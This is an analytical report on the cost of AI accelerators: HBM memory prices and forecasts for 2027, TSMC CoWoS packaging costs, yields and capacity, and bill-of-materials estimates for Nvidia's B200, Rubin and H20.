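The vias take up space on the die. In a comparison by Patel and colleagues, SK Hynix's DDR4 die stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3 die stores 0.16, so the DDR4 die fits 85% more data into the same area. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), the company's chief executive said that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of DDR5, and expected that ratio to grow with each generation. If density accounts for a factor of 1.85, the other 1.6 or so has to come mostly from HBM's lower yields.

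Industry totals give a rough check on Micron's figure. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM takes 18% of the three big makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, 22% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2027, but provides 8%, 9% and 13% of the data capacity. These shares imply that a gigabyte of HBM uses about 2.5 times the wafer area of other DRAM in 2025 and 2.9 times in 2026 and 2027. These ratios are a little below Micron's, probably because "other DRAM" includes older products that store less per wafer than DDR5.

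A maker that moves a wafer from DDR5 to HBM gives up about three gigabytes of DDR5 for every gigabyte of HBM it gains, and expects the HBM price to make up for the loss. This links the price of HBM to the price of ordinary memory.

### Gigabytes times price

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its component estimates, calculates memory cost as

HBM cost per accelerator = gigabytes × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

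The last term accounts for memory lost in failed packages. It is close to 1, so the calculations below leave it out. Analysts usually quote HBM prices per gigabit. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so $1.50 per gigabit is $12 per gigabyte.

The table separates the two factors. The first three rows use the same $12 per gigabyte, roughly the price Korean media reported for Samsung's HBM3E, to show the effect of capacity alone. The H100 used an older generation of HBM, so $960 is not what Nvidia paid. The last two rows are for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the B300 generation, with eight stacks of HBM4 at 36 GB each.

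| Accelerator | HBM | Price per GB | HBM cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | $12 | $960 |
| B200 | 192 GB | $12 | $2,300 |
| B300 | 288 GB | $12 | $3,460 |
| Rubin, at $560 per stack | 288 GB | $15.60 | $4,480 |
| Rubin, after a 79% price rise | 288 GB | $27.80 | $8,020 |

From the H100 to the B300, growth in capacity alone multiplied memory cost per accelerator by 3.6. From the B300 to Rubin, capacity stays the same, so the whole increase comes from a higher price per gigabyte. A forecaster who fitted a trend to memory cost per accelerator through 2025 would have been measuring growth in capacity, with no reason to expect the price-driven rise that followed.

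Capacity is also hard to forecast. AMD's MI455 has 432 GB, 50% more than Rubin, according to Blocks and Files' *High-bandwidth memory v4 supply takes shape* (2026). In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra, the version due after Rubin, to have 1,024 GB. In June 2026, TrendForce put it at 384 GB. The two sources may count different packages as one GPU, but the figure could fall further. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), by August 2026 Nvidia was considering 8-high stacks and the older HBM4 instead of the 12-high HBM4E it had planned, because memory was scarce and HBM4E's yield was uncertain. An 8-high version with the same dies would have 256 GB.

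Shorter HBM stacks reduce price by a smaller proportion than they reduce capacity. udn's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*, a Taiwanese news report, relays TrendForce's estimate that an 8-high stack will cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit than a 12-high one in 2027, because each stack needs one base die whatever its height. If a stack's price is a fixed amount F plus an amount d for each DRAM die, a 10% premium means that F equals 3d, and a 20% premium means that F equals 8d. The fixed part is then 20% to 40% of the price of a 12-high stack. Moving from 12 layers to 8 therefore removes a third of the memory but only 20% to 27% of the price.

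The saving is still large enough that TrendForce expects 8-high HBM4 to overtake 12-high in the second half of 2027. A forecast that applies the expected price rise to today's memory capacity will therefore overstate both the memory cost of some 2027 accelerators and the number of requests they can serve at once.

### Annual contracts and the comparison with DDR5

HBM buyers and makers usually agree on a year's price and volume in advance, and the price can be out of date before the first delivery. Nvidia opened talks on 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers had the stronger position, and early 2026 prices for HBM3E were well below 2025 prices, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Within a few months, cloud companies were buying more server memory than expected, DRAM ran short, and DDR5 contract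 prices jumped. Makers then reopened some of the cheap HBM contracts. By December, TrendForce expected HBM3E to cost slightly more in 2026 than in 2025.

A forecaster who had seen the actual contract prices in the summer of 2025 would have predicted a fall in 2026 and got the direction wrong, even though contract prices are normally the best evidence available.

DDR5 would have been a better guide, because makers choose between the two products by comparing what a wafer earns from each:

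revenue per wafer = working gigabits per wafer × price per gigabit

If an HBM wafer holds a third as many working gigabits as a DDR5 wafer, HBM has to sell for three times as much per gigabit to earn the same revenue. HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much per gigabit as server DDR5, so an HBM wafer earned roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as a DDR5 wafer. TrendForce expected the price multiple to shrink to between one and two by the end of 2026, well below the threefold price needed to match DDR5's revenue per wafer. DDR5 sold as 64 GB server modules overtook HBM in revenue per wafer and in profitability as early as the first quarter of 2026. By August, some DDR5 prices had nearly quadrupled in a year and HBM's profitability was about 40 percentage points behind DDR5's, according to Korean press reports summarised in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK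 hynix* (2026).

The same reasoning gives a rough forecast for the next contract. HBM3E sells for about $1.50 per gigabit, and if that is one to two times the price of server DDR5, then DDR5 sells for $0.75 to $1.50. HBM would have to sell for three times as much as DDR5, or $2.25 to $4.50, to earn the same revenue per wafer. This range is wide and probably too low, since HBM also costs more to process and makers care about profit rather than revenue. But DDR5 contract prices change every quarter, so a forecaster can update the range months before the next HBM contract price is known.

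Makers may accept less than full parity with DDR5, because they want to keep a large customer such as Nvidia supplied and because a company that leaves the HBM market for a year may struggle to win its place back. But in 2026 the comparison with DDR5 gave them a strong argument for higher prices. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) describes talks on 2027 supply as stuck from the second quarter until at least mid-August because makers were asking for steep increases.

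### What HBM4 cost in 2026

HBM4 costs more to make than HBM3E because it has many more data connections, which enlarge the DRAM dies, and because some makers have moved the base die to an advanced logic process. SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, and Wang and Chen report that this raised production cost by about 30%. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (May 2025) used such differences to forecast the price, but the premium turned out to be larger. In November 2025, the Korean press reported that Nvidia was paying SK Hynix in the mid-$500s per stack, more than 50% above the mid-$300s for a 12-high HBM3E stack.

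Later reports were higher still. In January 2026, industry sources expected 12-high HBM4 to exceed $600, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Supply About Two-Thirds of NVIDIA HBM4* (2026). In February, Samsung was asking for about $700, according to a Yonhap report relayed in PC Gamer's *And I thought DDR5 prices were bad*. These are all leaked prices, and Samsung's is an asking price. TrendForce later estimated a 2026 price of at least $2.05 per gigabit, or at least $590 for a 36 GB stack.

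The reports disagree more about the price of HBM3E than about the price of HBM4. PC Gamer's $700 for an HBM4 stack was supposedly 20% to 30% above the price of HBM3E, which would put an HBM3E stack at $540 to $580 instead of the mid-$300s. Depending on which reports a forecaster combines, an HBM4 stack costs almost the same as an HBM3E stack or twice as much. Dollar prices per gigabit are safer to use than percentage increases between leaked prices.

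### Forecasts for 2027

In June 2026, TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to rise by "multiples" in 2027, without giving a number. By August, analysts cited in the Korean press expected a rise of more than 50%, and UBS expected about 79%. At the end of September, TrendForce raised its forecast to 121%. In October, KB Securities, a Korean broker, forecast a rise of more than 100% for Samsung alone, according to the Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*. In November, TrendForce forecast a 122% rise, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, according to Sean's (2026) report from the firm's Seoul event, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*.

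The table applies each forecast to the Rubin example, starting from eight stacks at $560, or $4,480.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Rise in average HBM price in 2027 | Eight HBM4 stacks in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts in the Korean press | August | over 50% | over $6,700 |
| UBS | August | about 79% | about $8,000 |
| KB Securities, Samsung only | October | over 100% | over $9,000 |
| TrendForce | November | 122% | about $9,900 |

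The percentages are for the average gigabit of HBM sold, and part of any rise in that average comes from customers moving to the more expensive generation. TrendForce's numbers allow an estimate of that part. HBM4 makes up 31% of shipments in 2026 and 51% in 2027. If it costs $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 and the average is $1.67, the rest must cost about $1.50. With both prices fixed, the shift to HBM4 would raise the average by only 7%, to $1.78. Nearly all of the forecast rise therefore comes from higher prices for the same products and from HBM4E, an improved HBM4 for which makers have discussed $5 per gigabit or more. Applying the average increase to an HBM4 stack is thus a reasonable approximation.

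Contract talks for 2027 ended in October. SK Hynix told investors on 28 October that it had agreed 2027 prices and volumes with its main customers and that the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow significantly. Samsung said the next day that it had sold its whole 2027 supply at prices in line with its targets. The Korean news agency Newspim reported that neither company disclosed the size of the price increase. By early November, a few companies therefore knew the 2027 price, and everyone else still had to estimate it.

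The most specific leaks come from an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities quoted in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026). He put Samsung's HBM4 contracts at about $4 to the high $4s per gigabit and said some of SK Hynix's had risen to the low $3s after renegotiation. Eight stacks hold 2,304 gigabits, so they would cost about $7,400 at $3.20 per gigabit and $11,100 at $4.80. Two otherwise identical accelerators could differ by about $3,700 in production cost because their memory came from different suppliers, or because one designer signed its contract earlier.

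UBS made its forecast before the autumn talks, and later reports mostly point to higher prices. The $8,000 it implies for a Rubin-class accelerator is now better treated as the lower part of a plausible range of roughly $7,000 to $11,000. If TrendForce is right, $9,000 to $10,000 is most likely.

Forecasts of the whole market have become outdated just as quickly. In December 2025, Micron projected that HBM sales would grow from $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, two years earlier than it had previously forecast. TrendForce now expects HBM shipments to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027 and prices to rise by 122%. Even if 2026 sales only matched 2025 sales, that growth would bring the 2027 total to at least $117 billion.

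### The case for a turn

Memory has always been a cyclical business. High prices lead makers to overinvest, the extra supply makes prices collapse, and makers cut back until the next shortage (Fortune, 2026). HBM is newer than this cycle, but the falling contract prices of mid-2025 suggest that it is also subject to it.

Small imbalances between supply and demand move DRAM prices sharply. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) estimated that supply would fall only 1% to 2% short of demand in 2026, a year in which some DDR5 prices nearly quadrupled. Buyers building data centres will pay very high prices for the last few gigabytes a server needs, because the rest of the server is useless without them. By the same reasoning, a surplus of a few per cent could bring prices down quickly.

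Prices could fall a long way before production costs limited the decline. *Micron* (Otto, 2026) gives the company's forecast gross margin for the quarter ending in spring 2026 as 81%, up from 57% two quarters earlier. At that margin, Micron would spend 19 cents on production for every dollar of sales. If prices halved and costs stayed the same, its margin would still be 62%. The figures cover all of Micron's memory, not only HBM, but they mean that better HBM yields can do little to lower the price while the shortage lasts. A forecast based on manufacturing cost, as one might use for a logic die, would account for only about a fifth of the price of HBM.

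TrendForce expects Samsung and SK Hynix to raise their combined TSV capacity, the usual measure of how much HBM they can make, from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, an increase of 42%. Micron expects the first wafers from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027 and a second Idaho factory to be running by the end of 2028. But TrendForce doesn't expect new DRAM plants to begin meaningful production until the second half of 2027 or to add substantially to supply until 2028. HBM will absorb much of the new output, because each wafer devoted to it yields about a third as many gigabytes as a wafer of standard DRAM.

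Demand for memory could weaken before supply grows. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that the large cloud companies will raise their capital spending by 50% in 2027, and that memory, including the flash chips used for storage, will grow from 47% of that spending to 68%. For every $100 they spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, including $102 on memory. Spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48, even though TrendForce also expects shipments of AI chips to grow by 54%. These forecasts are consistent only if the companies buy many more chips while spending less on buildings, networks and the rest of the hardware. They seem more likely either to spend more than forecast, though some already spent more cash than they earned in 2026, or to refuse some of the memory at these prices.

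Forecasts differ on when memory prices will stop rising. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts*, from late November 2026, reports that TrendForce expects quarterly increases in ordinary DRAM prices to shrink and prices possibly to level off in the second half of 2027. BNP Paribas, a French bank, expects supply and demand to come close to balance by mid-2027, a year earlier than it previously forecast, and thinks prices could start to fall then. Micron, by contrast, expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Micron has a commercial interest in customers believing this, but it also has direct knowledge of their orders.

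A fall in DDR5 prices in mid-2027 would have little effect on the price of HBM for 2027 accelerators, which makers and buyers have already agreed on, but it would matter for 2028 prices. Nvidia opened talks for 2026 supply in May 2025, and makers began discussing 2027 supply in the second quarter of 2026, so DDR5 prices in the spring and summer of 2027 will probably determine whether makers or buyers have the advantage in negotiations for 2028.

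Longer contracts may slow the decline. SK Hynix plans to sell more than half of its 2027 and 2028 output under long-term agreements, and Samsung wants such deals to cover 70% of its capacity by 2030. These agreements fix the volume and either fix the price or let it move within a set range, and makers want customers to pay 25% to 30% in advance. Goldman Sachs calculated that ordinary DRAM prices would have to fall 32% to 51% below its forecasts before Samsung's customers gained by abandoning their contracts and forfeiting the prepayment, and 38% to 54% below for SK Hynix's customers. If prices fell by less than that, buyers would keep paying the agreed price, so production costs could stay high for a year or more after the market price had dropped.

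For 2027, a forecaster can use a fairly narrow price range for HBM, and the main uncertainty is which supplier's price applies. The 2028 range has to be much wider. Eight 36 GB stacks will cost around $10,000 if prices stay at TrendForce's 2027 level, but about $4,500 if they return to the early HBM4 price.

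## Advanced packaging: capacity, price and the cost of failed packages

TSMC joins the logic dies and HBM for nearly every accelerator, using its CoWoS packaging. Epoch AI estimates that packaging accounted for 15% of component spending in the last quarter of 2025 (range 11% to 19%), down from 19% at the start of 2024. This share excludes the dies and memory lost in failed packages, which Epoch counts under logic and memory.

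### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate, which is also the order of assembly. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps for the original version, CoWoS-S. TSMC makes copper vias, like those in HBM dies, part of the way through a blank silicon wafer, then builds several layers of fine copper wiring on top. The wafer contains no transistors and will become the interposers, the wiring layers that connect the processor dies to the memory.

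In the chip-on-wafer stage, machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder that joins them. Resin fills the gaps and encases the dies. TSMC then turns the wafer over and grinds it down to about 100 micrometres, which exposes the vias from behind. In the last stage, TSMC cuts the wafer into separate packages and solders each one to a substrate, a small circuit board that links the package to the rest of the accelerator.

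A CoWoS-S interposer is a single piece of silicon, which limits its size. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, explain that lithography machines expose at most 26 by 33 mm at once, so TSMC has to stitch several exposures together, and that larger interposers may crack because the silicon is so thin. TSMC's *CoWoS* page gives the limit as 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm².

In CoWoS-L, TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded interposer, only where neighbouring chips need the finest wiring. The interposer's coarser copper layers carry power and the remaining signals. The first CoWoS-L packages, 3.5 reticles in size, entered volume production in 2024. TechInsights' teardown *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found CoWoS-L in the B200, the first Nvidia accelerator to use bridges instead of a single silicon interposer.

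### Two estimates for the B200

TSMC processes a whole interposer wafer at a time, so the bottom-up estimate resembles the one for a logic die:

packaging cost per working package = packaging wafer price ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Epoch AI assumes $12,000 per wafer for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L. Slides from the market research firm Yole Group, *Fan-out Panel Level Packaging* (2025), give Nvidia's Blackwell package an area of about 2,740 mm² and show 16 interposers of roughly that size on a wafer. At the CoWoS-L price, a B200 package therefore costs about $1,120 at a 95% yield and $1,330 at 80%. A package of the same size would cost about $790 at the CoWoS-S price and a 95% yield.

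Epoch AI's top-down estimate starts with TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging. Epoch multiplies this by CoWoS's share of that revenue (70% to 85%) and by Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity (63% to 70%). It then raises the result by up to 30%, because Nvidia's packages are probably harder to make than average, and divides it by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell accelerators.

TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about $122 billion. TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) relays a Taiwanese report that advanced packaging brought in roughly 8% of that revenue. The midpoints of Epoch's ranges imply that Nvidia spent about $5.8 billion on packaging, or $1,220 per accelerator. Epoch assumes that the B300 costs 25% to 40% more to package than the B200. If half the units were B300s, the B200's packaging cost was about $1,050.

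The packaging share of revenue is uncertain. According to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), TSMC said advanced packaging was approaching 10% of revenue. At 10%, the B200 estimate rises to $1,310. Both top-down figures are probably too high because they attribute all of Nvidia's packaging to Blackwell, although TSMC also packaged older H20s and H200s in 2025. Epoch has since put Nvidia's share of 2025 CoWoS capacity at 58.5%, which lowers the two figures to $920 and $1,150.

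The two methods therefore agree to within a few hundred dollars. TSMC's revenue provides another check on the assumed wafer prices. At Epoch's prices, the four big designers spent $8.3 billion on 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, so the full capacity would have been worth about $9.5 billion. That matches TSMC's accounts if packaging was 10% of revenue and CoWoS was about three-quarters of packaging. If packaging was only 8%, wafer prices must have been about 20% lower, or around $13,500 for CoWoS-L. So Epoch's price of $17,000 is a reasonable central value for 2025, but it is more likely too high than too low.

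### Larger packages, fewer per wafer

Packages are getting larger, and larger packages, like larger dies, waste more of a round wafer. The table uses a $17,000 wafer and a 98% yield throughout. The counts for 3.3 and 9 reticles come from Yole Group, and the count for 5.5 reticles comes from TrendForce.

| Interposer size | Packages per wafer | Packaging cost per package | Cost per reticle of area |
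|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 16 | $1,080 | $330 |
| 5.5 reticles | 7 | $2,480 | $450 |
| 9 reticles | 4 | $4,340 | $480 |

Increasing a package from 3.3 to 5.5 reticles adds 67% to its area but multiplies the cost by 2.3, with no change in TSMC's prices. According to a report relayed by TrendForce, Rubin is a 5.5-reticle package, and a wafer may hold as few as four of them. Yole fits four 9-reticle packages on a wafer, so seven is a better guess for 5.5-reticle packages.

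TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028. If square, it would measure about 110 mm on a side, and a wafer would hold at most three. TSMC is therefore developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a square panel. TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026) gives a panel size of 310 by 310 mm, 36% more area than a wafer, and forecasts pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. Yole expects panels of about this size to cost 10% to 13% less per unit of area than wafers. That would save $250 to $320 on a Rubin package.

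### What a failed package destroys

TSMC tests dies and memory stacks before it joins them, but it can test the finished package only afterwards. By then solder and resin hold everything together, and nobody can recover the good parts from a package that fails. The designer has to buy enough dies and memory for the failures as well as the successes, so

cost of dies and HBM per working package = (cost of dies + cost of HBM) ÷ packaging yield

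A B200 contains about $920 of logic dies and $2,880 of HBM, at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch assumes, for a total of $3,800. At an 80% yield, TSMC has to start 1.25 packages for every one that works. The dies and memory then cost $4,750 per working accelerator, of which $950 is scrap. Scrap adds 25% to the cost of the parts, although only 20% of the packages fail, because the loss is spread over only the packages that work.

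A forecast should count yield only once. The forecaster should divide the bottom-up packaging cost by yield, because TSMC also uses interposer area on packages that fail. The top-down cost already accounts for yield, because it spreads TSMC's revenue over working units. The circuit board and power components need no yield adjustment either, because assemblers add them after the package has passed its tests.

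At the same packaging yield, failed packages cost more when the parts are more expensive. In the table, the 2026 Rubin contains $4,480 of HBM and the 2027 Rubin $9,900, which follows TrendForce's price forecast. Each Rubin also contains two logic dies that together cost about $1,080, assuming a $20,000 N3 wafer and a 60% die yield.

| Packaging yield | Scrap per B200 ($3,800 of parts) | Scrap per Rubin, 2026 ($5,560) | Scrap per Rubin, 2027 ($11,000) |
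|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $2,050 | $2,990 | $5,920 |
| 80% | $950 | $1,390 | $2,750 |
| 90% | $420 | $620 | $1,220 |
| 95% | $200 | $290 | $580 |
| 98% | $80 | $110 | $220 |

The 80% figure fits the early B200 better than anything TSMC now makes in volume. Epoch's cost estimate for the B200 used a yield range of 65% to 95%. Its later model of component demand puts yields at 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat lower for CoWoS-L, after a mask change fixed an early problem in late 2024. A TSMC executive said in May that yields on 5.5-reticle packages had passed 98% (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). By August, another executive claimed yields of up to 99% for some customers' products (TrendForce, 2026).

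These are a supplier's own figures, and TSMC has not said whether they include packages that fail in later testing. A yield of 95% to 98% is still a sensible assumption for established CoWoS packages in 2027. A new format needs a lower assumption in its first year, as the B200 did, and high memory prices make that lower yield more expensive. At 2027 HBM prices, panels would lose their cost saving over wafers if their yield were two to three percentage points lower.

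High memory prices also protect TSMC from cheaper competitors. Chang and Chao cite reports of a yield of about 90% for EMIB-T, Intel's rival process. A yield of 90% rather than 98% would add about $1,000 in lost dies and memory to the cost of a Rubin-class accelerator in 2027. Intel would therefore have to charge roughly 40% less than TSMC's $2,480 to match TSMC's total cost.

### Capacity from 2023 to 2027

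TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures are analysts' estimates, in wafers per month.

| End of year | Estimated TSMC capacity |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–140,000 |
| 2027 (planned) | 200,000–227,000 |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 are those Epoch AI uses. For 2026, Epoch gives 90,000 to 110,000, and TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000. Forecasts have tended to rise. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expected 88,000 by the end of 2026, but in March Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gave TSMC's target as 125,000. For 2027, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports a target of 227,000, and Asianet Newsable (2026) cites more than 200,000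 from Taiwan's China Times.

Growth in wafers per month overstates growth in accelerators when packages are getting larger. The lower of the two press figures for 2026 is 106,000 wafers a month, which would carry 1.7 million packages at 16 per wafer. The 227,000 wafers a month planned for 2027 would carry 1.6 million if every package were 5.5 reticles, at seven per wafer. TSMC won't move all its customers to that size in one year, so output will grow, but by much less than the number of wafers.

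Testing may hold output back further. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the H100 generation and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Manufacturing equipment also takes longer to arrive, up to eight months instead of three to six.

### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Capacity then grew faster than their demand, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% during 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the rise to chips that carry more memory, such as the B300, and to US export controls that blocked much of China's demand for HBM.

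Logic wafers were a looser constraint throughout. The four designers took only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers. They could not do the same for packaging and HBM, because AI already took most of both.

Other customers used some of the 16% of CoWoS capacity outside that 84% share. Epoch notes that CoWoS-S had spare capacity in mid-2025, while CoWoS-L capacity for Blackwell remained tight. TSMC could convert some CoWoS-S lines to CoWoS-L, a plan that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*.

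By 2026 both advanced packaging and memory were in short supply. In June, TrendForce relayed an estimate that CoWoS supply was about 20% below demand and would be about 10% below by the end of the year, with further improvement in 2027. If memory limits how many accelerators a designer can build, adding packaging lines will not increase output. In that case, a failed package costs more than the scrap table shows, because the designer cannot buy eight replacement memory stacks and loses the sale of an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars.

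### The price rise reported in October 2026

In October 2026, China Times cited supply-chain sources in reporting that TSMC was preparing to raise CoWoS prices by 10% to 20%. Asianet Newsable repeated the range, and Tom's Hardware reported the upper figure, noting that TSMC had not confirmed it.

TSMC's public remarks that month neither support nor rule out an increase. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company's chief financial officer told investors on 15 October that it would ensure enough CoWoS capacity for its customers. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said TSMC was working to reduce packaging costs. TSMC's gross margin was 66% in the third quarter and customers are competing for capacity, so lower costs may not lead to lower prices.

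The full 20% increase would raise the price of a CoWoS-L wafer from $17,000 to $20,400. That would add about $220 to a B200 and $500 to a 5.5-reticle Rubin package, while TrendForce's HBM forecast would add $5,400 to the Rubin accelerator. The number of packages per wafer also affects cost more than the price increase does. If a wafer holds four Rubin packages instead of seven, each costs about $1,860 more, even without the price increase.

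## From component costs to the price of an accelerator

Nvidia's B200 costs around $6,400 to make and reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Most of that price is Nvidia's margin, so a forecaster who starts from component prices also has to judge how the margin will change when costs do.

### The B200's bill of materials

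| Item | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| CoWoS-L packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and HBM lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Auxiliary components | about $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

The auxiliary figure is the total minus the other items. It covers the circuit board, the power delivery hardware, and the assembly and testing of the module. The amount is plausible because the same things cost about $250 for Google's TPU v5e and about $800 for AMD's MI355X, according to Epoch AI's later data set on chip components.

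About three-quarters of the value lost in failed packages is memory. Adding that loss to the HBM row brings memory to about 57% of the B200's cost.

Two of the costs assumed in the $6,400 estimate now look too high for a B200. The $1,000 for packaging losses corresponds to a yield of about 80%, but TSMC's CoWoS yields have since risen above 95%. Epoch also priced HBM at $15 per gigabyte, while Korean media reported a price of about $12 for Samsung's HBM3E. With a 95% yield and $12 memory, the estimate falls to about $5,000. The 2027 memory contracts will push the cost back up.

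### Which inputs make the estimate uncertain

Most of these inputs are trade secrets, so Epoch AI gave them ranges and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from each range, calculates the cost of a B200, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. For die yield and HBM price, Epoch used triangular distributions, in which values near the peak are more likely than values near the ends. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the component data set describes a simulation with 10,000 draws and a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

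The table shows how much the cost of a B200 changes when one input moves across its full range while the others stay at their central values. The changes include the effect on scrap.

| Input | Range | Change in B200 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging yield | 65% to 95% | $1,850 |
| Five inputs to the packaging price, all moved together | see packaging estimate above | $770 |
| Logic die yield | 40% to 70%, peak at 60% | $730 |
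| HBM price per GB | $14 to $17, peak at $15 | $720 |

Packaging yield matters more than twice as much as any other input. Epoch's interval for the cost of failed packages runs from $420, at a yield of about 90%, to $1,700, at about 69%.

Epoch fixed the wafer price at $17,000 in this estimate, though its later data set uses $16,000 to $19,000 for N5 wafers. At $19,000, a B200 would cost only about $130 more, so fixing the price had little effect on the result.

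Epoch's HBM range describes what memory cost in 2025. TrendForce forecasts an average HBM price of about $30 per gigabyte in 2027, far above the top of that range, so a forecaster who reused the range for 2027 would almost certainly miss the true cost. Epoch's estimate also leaves out research and development, software, networking and everything else outside the accelerator module.

### Checking the cost model against the H20 write-down

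A US export restriction made it possible to check Epoch's estimates of production costs. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a slower accelerator that Nvidia had designed for China, which left Nvidia with chips it could not sell. Companies record inventory at production cost, so a write-down of unsold chips roughly equals the number of chips multiplied by the cost of making one.

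Epoch AI divided Nvidia's disclosed $1.9 billion inventory write-down by its own estimate of the H20's bill of materials and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which implies a cost of roughly $2,700 to $3,200 each. A July 2025 Reuters report, published in Business Day as *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025), cited unnamed sources who put Nvidia's existing H20 stock in the same range.

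The agreement makes a large error in the H20 estimate unlikely. If the chips had cost 30% less than Epoch assumed, $1.9 billion would have covered about 930,000 of them, or about 500,000 if they had cost 30% more.

The match is less precise than it looks, however. Nvidia (2025) attributed its $4.5 billion charge to excess inventory and purchase obligations, so the check depends on using only the inventory part. Nvidia had first expected a charge of $5.5 billion but saved about $1 billion by reusing materials (Fortune, 2025), so the inventory it wrote down may have included parts and half-finished chips. The Reuters figure may cover only finished chips.

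The H20 is also from the same generation as the H100, and Epoch assumes that TSMC packages that generation with the mature CoWoS-S process. The check supports Epoch's general method and its prices for older parts, but it provides no evidence about CoWoS-L yield, the most uncertain input for the B200.

### How the component shares moved

Epoch AI applied the same kind of bill of materials to every accelerator from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and multiplied by the number produced. It gives two ranges for each component's share of spending. For the narrow range, it varies only that component's cost. For the wide range, it sets that component's cost at one extreme and the costs of all the others at the opposite extreme.

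| Component | Share, Q1 2024 | Narrow range | Wide range | Share, Q4 2025 | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 48–56% | 42–62% | 63% | 60–67% | 54–73% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 12–17% | 10–20% | 13% | 10–16% | 9–19% |
| Packaging | 19% | 14–24% | 12–27% | 15% | 11–19% | 9–22% |
| Auxiliary | 15% | 13–18% | 11–21% | 10% | 8–10% | 7–12% |

The rise in memory's share is well supported, since its narrow ranges for the two quarters do not overlap. Packaging's fall from 19% to 15% is less certain, because its ranges overlap heavily. But the ranges probably overstate the doubt about whether packaging's share fell. If Epoch's packaging price is too high in one quarter, it is probably too high in the other, and the error largely cancels when the quarters are compared.

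The four designers' spending on CoWoS rose from $4.0 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025, even though its share of component spending fell. Total component spending grew from $22 billion to $52 billion. HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of that growth, rising from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion. Nvidia made up 77% of component spending in the last quarter of 2025, so the shares mostly reflect its own accelerators and its move to the B300.

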